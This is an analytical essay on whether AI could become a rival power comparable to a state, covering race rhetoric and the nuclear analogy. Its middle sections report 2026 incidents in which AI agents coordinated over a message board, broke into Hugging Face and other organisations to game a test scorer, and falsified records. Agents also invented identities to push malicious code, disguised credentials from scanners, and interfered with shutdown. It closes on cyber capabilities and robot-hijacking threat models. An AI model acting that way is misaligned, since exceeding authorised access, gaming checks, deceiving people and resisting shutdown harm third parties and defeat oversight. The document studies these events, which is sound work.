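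*Threat inflation* means describing a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, but it was still reasonable to treat Soviet missiles as a matter of survival because they could have killed millions of people. A critic who shows that someone is securitizing AI, or treating it as a matter of survival, has therefore not yet shown that the danger is exaggerated.

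Max also suggests how the language might become self-fulfilling. He draws on a psychological finding that people think about nearby things in concrete detail and about distant things in abstractions. Engineers who negotiate a technical standard with foreign colleagues learn what those colleagues want. Leaders who treat AGI as a matter of national survival move the work into secret programmes, where they have little contact with the other side and reason from an image of the enemy. The other side sees the secrecy and does the same, and each government can then cite the other's secrecy as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

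This is plausible, but Max offers a way to classify AI systems rather than a test of whether the loop occurs. His main comparison is also awkward for his argument. He observes that the European Union kept buying Russian gas while its security relations with Moscow collapsed, and that the trade did not change Russia's strategy. Europeans who treated the gas as ordinary business underestimated a threat rather than inflating one.

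Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, provides more evidence in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He examines what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that for national security, every month gained in AI development outweighs any risk that oversight could reduce. Part of his evidence comes from companies' 2025 responses to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan.

| Company | The danger it described | What it asked for |
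|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from a patchwork of state rules |
| Google | A global competition that policy decisions would settle | Federal law that overrides state laws on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | China's progress on powerful AI, and developers moving abroad for lack of energy | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, and government capacity to test powerful systems |

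Abiri reads these as pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. This reading fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic, since a government that can test powerful systems is better placed to regulate them. It is also unclear from the submissions whether the companies believed their own warnings. Stronger evidence comes from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes for a Senate hearing on privacy that included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Listeners have reason to discount a threat that companies use to support their positions on privacy, monopoly and AI.

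Abiri then asks whether the sacrifice would be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about security. It would be only if it produced a lasting lead, if the rules slowed companies down enough to matter, and if being first added more safety than rapid, lightly supervised deployment took away.

He is most persuasive when he argues that a lead in AI is short-lived. On a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had far more AI computing power and nearly twelve times the private investment. If a country skips a three-month safety review and its rivals catch up within a year, it has given up the review for good in return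 for an advantage that lasts months.

The figures overstate the case a little. When the leader is close to full marks on a test, everyone behind it is bound to catch up, and the gap may be wider on harder work. Abiri also claims that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but subsidies and cheaper batteries deserve some of the credit.

More importantly, he accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year's lead brought decisive strategic benefits, as believers in dominance expect. His evidence is therefore strong against racing for an ordinary advantage but much weaker against racing for superintelligence. His objection to that race is that the winner might lose control of what it had built.

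He finds a narrower version of the same behaviour in China. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but kept security assessments and the requirement to uphold "core socialist values". He also complains that the governments that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety bound themselves only to meet again.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has criticised talk of an AI race for longer than most. In a 2018 paper, he and Stephen Cave distinguished three dangers: the harm such talk does when nobody is racing, the risk that it starts a race, and the dangers of the race itself. People who believe in a race may cut corners on safety even if their supposed competitor isn't racing. Abiri cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper on the subject, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, when explaining that the idea survives because companies want freedom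 from oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public expects competition everywhere.

The word "fiction" fits the claim that the United States and China are racing towards a single finish line better than it fits their rivalry as a whole. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and that goal was not the work of American lobbyists. A mistaken belief in a race can also become true when governments act on it. If both have spent years preparing because each believed the other was racing, telling them they were wrong at the start no longer helps much.

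### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Much of the language used to describe AI as a threat comes from the nuclear age. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that examine that period for lessons about AI, and collects the usual objections to the comparison.

Unlike a nuclear warhead, AI has thousands of uses, so a country that gave up advanced AI would give up useful medicine and software along with the weapons. Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies build most advanced AI, so a treaty between states would have to bind firms that never signed it. The bomb's power was clear after Hiroshima, but there is no comparable agreement about what AI can do.

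The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear non-proliferation worked as well as it did because of this scarcity, and even then it took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They see no equivalent obstacle to building AI, since the techniques are well known and hostile states can match the best models within months.

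Hatz reports that advocates of controlling chips disagree because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, a point Miotti also makes. Both sides are partly right, because training a leading model takes a great many chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy and run on far fewer. Nobody can copy a nuclear bomb this way. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium, because they are not radioactive.

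Hatz thinks that critics who stop here overlook the uses of the nuclear comparison. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would lock in America's lead. The lesson for AI is that a rival will not sign a treaty that keeps it in second place, no matter how little a model resembles a bomb. Soviet spies also penetrated the Manhattan Project, a warning to anyone planning to build superintelligence in secret and leave the safety work until the end. The comparison is much less useful for finding institutions to copy.

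### Which rival each criticism threatens

The criticisms do not bear equally on the two views they oppose.

| Criticism | State-rivalry view | AI-as-rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions adopt AI slowly | Hits hard, because armies are institutions and a lead in models is not yet a lead in war | Hits claims about a sudden takeover of the economy, but not a cyberattack by AI agents |
| The owners are responsible | Mostly misses, because the view already blames a government | Hits hard for as long as an owner can switch the system off |
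| Talk of a race serves companies and politicians | Hits hard, because the argument against rules depends on an enemy who has none | Mostly misses, because a race makes loss of control more likely |
| Talk of rogue machines flatters their makers | Misses | Hits the companies that say it, but not campaigners who want their products banned |
| AI is unlike nuclear weapons | Weakens deterrence modelled on the Cold War | Weakens bans modelled on non-proliferation |

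Only the first and last criticisms seriously weaken both views. Abiri attacks the case for racing China, but he also fears that racing governments will deploy AGI they cannot control, so he shares the AI-as-rival camp's main worry. By contrast, someone could accept all of Khlaaf's argument and still think that Beijing is the opponent.

### Interested speakers

A person who gains from a warning may still be right. British shipyards lobbied for a larger navy before 1914, and Germany really was building battleships. A speaker's interests are a good reason to check a claim against independent evidence, but not to dismiss it without checking.

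Some of those who warn about AI also ask for limits on their own industry, which would be an odd thing to do if the warnings were advertising. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and wants the government to be able to block releases, including his own company's. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with him, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing AI down to give humanity more time would probably be a good thing, if it were possible.

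A cynic could answer both points. Testing rules cost a large company a smaller share of its budget than they cost a small competitor. Clark is writing about a coordinated, global slowdown, and until one exists his view does not hurt Anthropic's business. But a cynic would find it harder to explain MIRI and ControlAI, which sell no AI and want governments to forbid superintelligence. They may exaggerate, since campaigners need attention and donations, but they are hardly trying to win customers for the AI companies.

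Calling AI just a tool can be profitable too. After the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open AI tools for defence. Platformer judged it mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety equipment while regulators considered limiting them. Nvidia sells chips to much of the AI industry and would sell fewer if governments decided that its customers were building a rival.

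## Do AI systems act together and for aims of their own?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. What they did is better evidence of AI's intentions than anything companies, campaigners or chip makers say.

Crowe judged Germany by what it had done over generations. By the same standard, an AI rival would need an aim that lasted beyond the task someone gave it. Its copies would have to pursue that aim in different situations, act together to achieve it, and keep going when people tried to stop them. An AI would need all of these traits to be a rival power, because each is common on its own. A chess program pursues checkmate relentlessly, ants coordinate, and ordinary malware resists removal.

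### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether AI can break into software. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. From 7 July, OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents at once, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but some attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

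Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The fullest account of what followed comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could redact non-public information. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

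The agents were trying to pass a test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

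These agents write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest and label each agent's apparent motives. Most agents appeared to have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
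| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and an agent's written reasons may not be its real reasons. Still, the labels fit what the agents did. The agents assigned to look for a link between Hugging Face and their own tasks found none, and the agent that had sent them seemed to lose interest in the attack.

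According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

### How well the agents worked together

Some of the coordination was impressive. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and far more computing time left. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents claimed ownership of tasks, asked others to hold off, and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Goldstein imagined AI systems developing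 institutions gradually, perhaps starting with a strike. These agents developed crude institutions in four days, though none dealt with the agents' owners or rights.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but would show the others how the scorer or the test environment worked. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

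The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, though. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances, because the flag had appeared in their records before they could pretend to have earned it. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment dropped its own version when it decided the risk to its task was too high.

The agents also got in each other's way by overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Armies and governments are often confused too, so this doesn't rule out the agents acting as one body. The reason agents followed instructions at all matters more.

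The agents acted together partly because they were credulous. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first took this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it. An outsider who had found the board could presumably have given orders as well, and an army that any outsider could command would not remain a threat to its neighbours for long.

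Training explains more of it. OpenAI teaches some of its models to delegate work to other agents, and the company thinks this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed agents to communicate. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether other agents had it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. Training had rewarded cooperation because it sometimes helped agents score well.

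So the agents need not have felt solidarity as fellow machines, but this explanation is not very reassuring. Companies want to sell teams of agents that divide up work and trust each other's results, so they will keep training models to cooperate. OpenAI now plans to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make them harder for other agents to mislead. But agents that can tell allies from impostors would also be better organised if they ever shared a harmful goal.

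### Whether the aim was their own

The state-rivalry and technology-not-rival camps can both point out that the agents had a common purpose only because OpenAI had set them all the same kind of test. Students facing an impossible exam may also conspire to steal the marking scheme. Their school should worry about this, but it wouldn't be evidence that the students wanted political power.

Hugging Face's investigation supports this reading. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it up, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's technical report calls the attack misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", which combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. On the message board, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

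The same report describes the attack as the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Supporters of the AI-as-rival view can accept that the agents were only trying to pass an exam and still find this alarming. Nobody planned the collective, and it formed around a trivial goal. If hundreds of agents will commit crimes together to pass an exam, they could use the same abilities for a more important goal.

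They can also point to how the agents' goals changed. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. This is close to what the power-seeking argument predicts, though one case does not prove the argument. The agents still seem to have wanted the access for the sake of the test, and neither report shows them planning to use it for anything else.

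A goal that outlasted individual agents would be stronger evidence. The handover between the two coordinating agents is a small example, because the work continued under an agent that had not begun it. In another example, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July, and agents created a new one by a different route within two days. But according to the technical report, these agents came from a model that had been in training while the old board existed. They had probably learned that leaving messages for others was useful and tried it again, which does not require a plan to take control.

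If the agents had a common loyalty, one would expect few to refuse, and refusals were rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace soon joined it. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that refused wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. When another agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get past security, and the agent complied. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

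That last finding seems to me the most worrying in the report. The agents could leave their owners uninformed without seeking power, because reporting the attack was nobody's task.

### Whether they behave this way elsewhere

The attack is harder to dismiss because agents other than OpenAI's have done similar things outside ExploitGym. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, detected unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

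Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Agents went out of bounds in about 21% of the 43 Mythos runs and 3% of the 35 Sol runs. This suggests a difference between the models, but the numbers are small and most of the incidents were part of the same line of activity.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left accounts that later agents found and used.

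In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond the challenge's limits even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. This counts against the view that agents misbehave only when given an impossible task. Mistakes in the instructions did lead some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits, but flaws in the task setup explain less here than they do at OpenAI.

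Other features of the test fit the narrow reading better. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Scientific American reported that the agents did not break out of their contained environment. AISI also had mixed evidence about when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and could not settle the question. This matters because an agent that invents a false identity to trick what it believes is a game character has different intentions from one that sets out to trick a real person, even if it types the same words.

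The same doubt applies to the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. If an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, the mistake is dangerous but gives little evidence about the agent's aims.

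Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another testing organisation disclosed cases on the same day as AISI, and that some of the attempts the two found had succeeded. OpenAI's training records contain milder cases from tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the documents it needed. Another had to post a message with a particular timestamp on a site that did not let it set the time. Both looked for a way around the restrictions, and the second found one and earned a reward for it.

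Agents from two companies behaved similarly on different tasks, so it would be wrong to treat July as a freak event. They responded to obstacles in similar ways, but they did not share a goal. German diplomats in 1905 used many methods to pursue one policy, whereas the agents used similar methods to pursue whatever task each had. The agents also observed different limits. OpenAI's agents vetoed a polite email to a stranger, while Anthropic's model, in AISI's test, invented people to deceive a stranger.

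After the attack, OpenAI also measured how often agents would compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. An aim that mostly disappears when the instructions change doesn't look like a settled ambition. OpenAI has an interest in this result, since it implies that customers are safe. Accidents also remain possible, because a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent started the message board.

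Laboratory research on models' goals is similarly mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models ranked the outcomes more consistently, which suggests that stable preferences may emerge as models grow. But the outcomes were imaginary, so the choices had no consequences for the models, and people who answer surveys consistently don't always act on their answers. To show that a model has an aim in the sense that matters to strategists, researchers would have to find it acting on the preferences it expressed in tasks that don't mention them.

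### Whether they resist being stopped

The attack on Hugging Face offers little evidence on this, because for most of the attack nobody tried to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs of similar behaviour. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to end the run.

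Agents that lost their access mostly reacted calmly. Early on 12 July many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. After Hugging Face cancelled the stolen login details, one of the remaining agents decided to wait, and another posted on the board that the details no longer worked. Some agents had earlier agreed to experiments that would end their own runs, whereas a state that gave up its existence this readily would not have lasted long enough to become a power.

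But agents did work hard to get past security measures. They disguised stolen credentials so that automated scanners would miss them, and they found new routes when OpenAI closed old ones. An agent pursuing a task might treat an off-switch as another security measure to get past. It would then be indifferent to being shut down only as long as the shutdown did not interfere with the task.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even in some runs where its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that said allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the model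 had been confused about priorities and was not trying to preserve itself. Palisade later found that some other models still interfered when explicitly told not to. In every version the model had unfinished work, so the experiments could not show whether it would resist shutdown after finishing.

AISI's worst case comes closer to resistance against people. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. OpenAI's agents, by comparison, showed little sign of trying to deceive people. They learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained faked entries. But these were small trials, and the agents' written reasons were about fooling the automated scorer.

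The records behind this evidence were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, to read most of them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

Stopping an AI system also depends on knowing what it has done. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and went beyond its authority without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse in two safety evaluations, which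 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not publicly identify.

These findings don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a hidden aim. An employee who files a false report may be stealing or may just have botched the job, and a manager can't tell which from the report alone. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* includes a more telling detail. The model had become less likely to give up when a task became hard, which is an improvement customers want. But in July, the longer OpenAI let its agents work on a problem, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in. Companies may find it hard to sell persistent agents that don't also treat limits as problems to solve.

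### What finding would settle it

OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the July investigation would not cover the questions that matter most here: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such questions after incidents like this, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

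An experiment could distinguish between the two readings more directly. Researchers could give many copies of a model different solvable tasks and a simple way to report a problem and stop. They could also let the copies communicate, give them some tempting access to other systems, and observe what they did after finishing. If the agents of 2026 were only trying to pass a badly designed test, nearly all of the misconduct should disappear. If they had aims of their own, some copies should keep gathering access or protecting one another after finishing, when no task would explain it.

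The researchers could then tell the copies to shut down. Evidence of independent intent would be very strong if copies that had completed unrelated tasks worked towards the same unassigned goal in several different settings, and evaded a shutdown that would not hurt their performance on those tasks. None of the 2026 incidents comes close to that combination. The agents coordinated far better than most people would have expected, but every goal that investigators identified came from a task that humans had set.

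A reassuring result would be harder to interpret, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, so good behaviour in an experiment like this might reflect only that training. Researchers would have to repeat the test in settings that the model took to be real, and look inside the model for signs that it was concealing something.

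## Could AI systems and robots match the power of a state?

An AI that hid a hostile aim would still need the means to act on it. A state's means are its skilled workers, armed forces, factories and energy, and its ability to keep them all supplied in a crisis. AI in 2026 has a good deal of skilled labour and cyber force but much less physical force, and it has no power stations of its own.

### Skilled labour

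Amodei's labour arithmetic counts hours of work, but those hours amount to power only if the copies can finish long and difficult jobs. The usual measure of this ability is the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, has an AI agent attempt them, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Task length is the time people need, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

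According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 61 hours. At 80% reliability, its horizon falls to about 70 minutes. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so figures for stronger models are little more than lower limits.

Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of the model doesn't help with a project that includes a task it always fails.

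Estimates of the pace of improvement depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 165 days with its older tasks and 131 days with a larger set. At the first rate the horizon grows less than fivefold in a year, and at the second almost sevenfold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. This is a problem for forecasts that treat every doubling as equally hard. Recent progress is still real, because recent models have been doubling their horizons in the harder range.

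Unlike most government work, each task is also self-contained and has an answer that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that judgement lags behind coding. Much of the work of a ministry or a general staff is more like designing a test than passing one, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

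Results from inside AI companies are lower still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% reliability, AI handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and broken tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR's human testers are new to each task. An expert in the subject might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. If AI improved as fast on real work as it has on benchmarks, it would close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or under two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October.

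### Research that speeds itself up

If AI could do AI research, it might fix its other weaknesses without waiting for people. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

METR researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about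 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

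Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both figures could still be right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes about half as long.

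Doubling the speed of research would not by itself start a runaway loop of self-improvement. Suppose one generation of AI takes a year to develop and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.3 times as much work, it will arrive in a little over ten months, and later ones will come sooner still. If it needs twice as much work, it will take 16 months, and progress will slow down. METR measured the speed of research, but outsiders know much less about how quickly the work gets harder. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the study.

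People also still supply much of what a self-sustaining loop would need. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through people using AI rather than AI working alone, although METR saw signs that this may soon change. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's 80% figure, and the redactions make it harder to tell who is right.

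Even without a full loop, the effect may be large enough to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Cyber force

Governments maintain agencies to break into foreign networks, and AI can now do part of that job. AISI tests this with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

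AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also completed a second simulation, involving the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved the second simulation before.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders or defensive software, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. With six successes in ten, an agent that can try three times has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, but a real defender who noticed the first attempt might change the passwords before the second. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had got it inside. The July attack on Hugging Face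 provides some of the missing evidence, because the agents got into a real company's servers and the company eventually removed them.

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends. However, only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solve nearly all of them, so the tasks can no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. Harder tests still show a difference between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

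These skills also spread to models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, whereas a company can switch off a model on its own servers.

A state's cyber force does more than break into networks. It may hide in one for months, wait for a political decision, and time the damage to help an army or a negotiator. AI agents that could only break in would be highly effective at crime or sabotage, but they would struggle to force a government to accept terms.

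### Robots and drones

States have their largest advantage over AI systems in physical force, even though the world has millions of robots and drones. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in factories at the end of 2024, and more than half of that year's new ones went to China. Nearly all industrial robots stay in one place and repeat a task. Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024, many with Chinese parts. Most attack drones fly only once, so an AI that could pilot all of them would still need factories, explosives and people to assemble and arm the next batch.

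Humanoid robots could in principle do those jobs, but there are far fewer of them. Analysts estimate that manufacturers shipped somewhat more than 10,000 in 2025, and Chinese companies made most of these. Recorded Future (2026), a company that studies security threats, repeats BMW's report that the Figure 02 humanoid has assisted in producing more than 30,000 cars, though people and ordinary industrial robots still build the cars. Fierce Network's *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat* mentions projections that China could eventually deploy up to 300 million humanoids, but gives no date. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who study the risks of advanced robots, treat lack of dexterity as the main limit on humanoids.

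Robots also need people to charge, repair and resupply them. If one technician could keep 20 robots running, a million robots would need 50,000 technicians, and if those technicians left, the force would soon stop working. An AI could do without technicians only when robots could repair other robots and make the spare parts.

### Hijacking machines that people already own

An AI might not have to build an army if it could take over machines that people had already bought. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine this danger in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper that first appeared in April 2025. They worry most about robots that can move around, handle objects and run an AGI on their own computers. They think such robots could be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker, which might be a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI. They compare a hijacked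 robot to a disloyal employee because it is already inside the home, factory or military base. The paper does not cover robots that an enemy army builds for its own use.

Their main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs might be slow if robots had replaced the people who knew how to do them.

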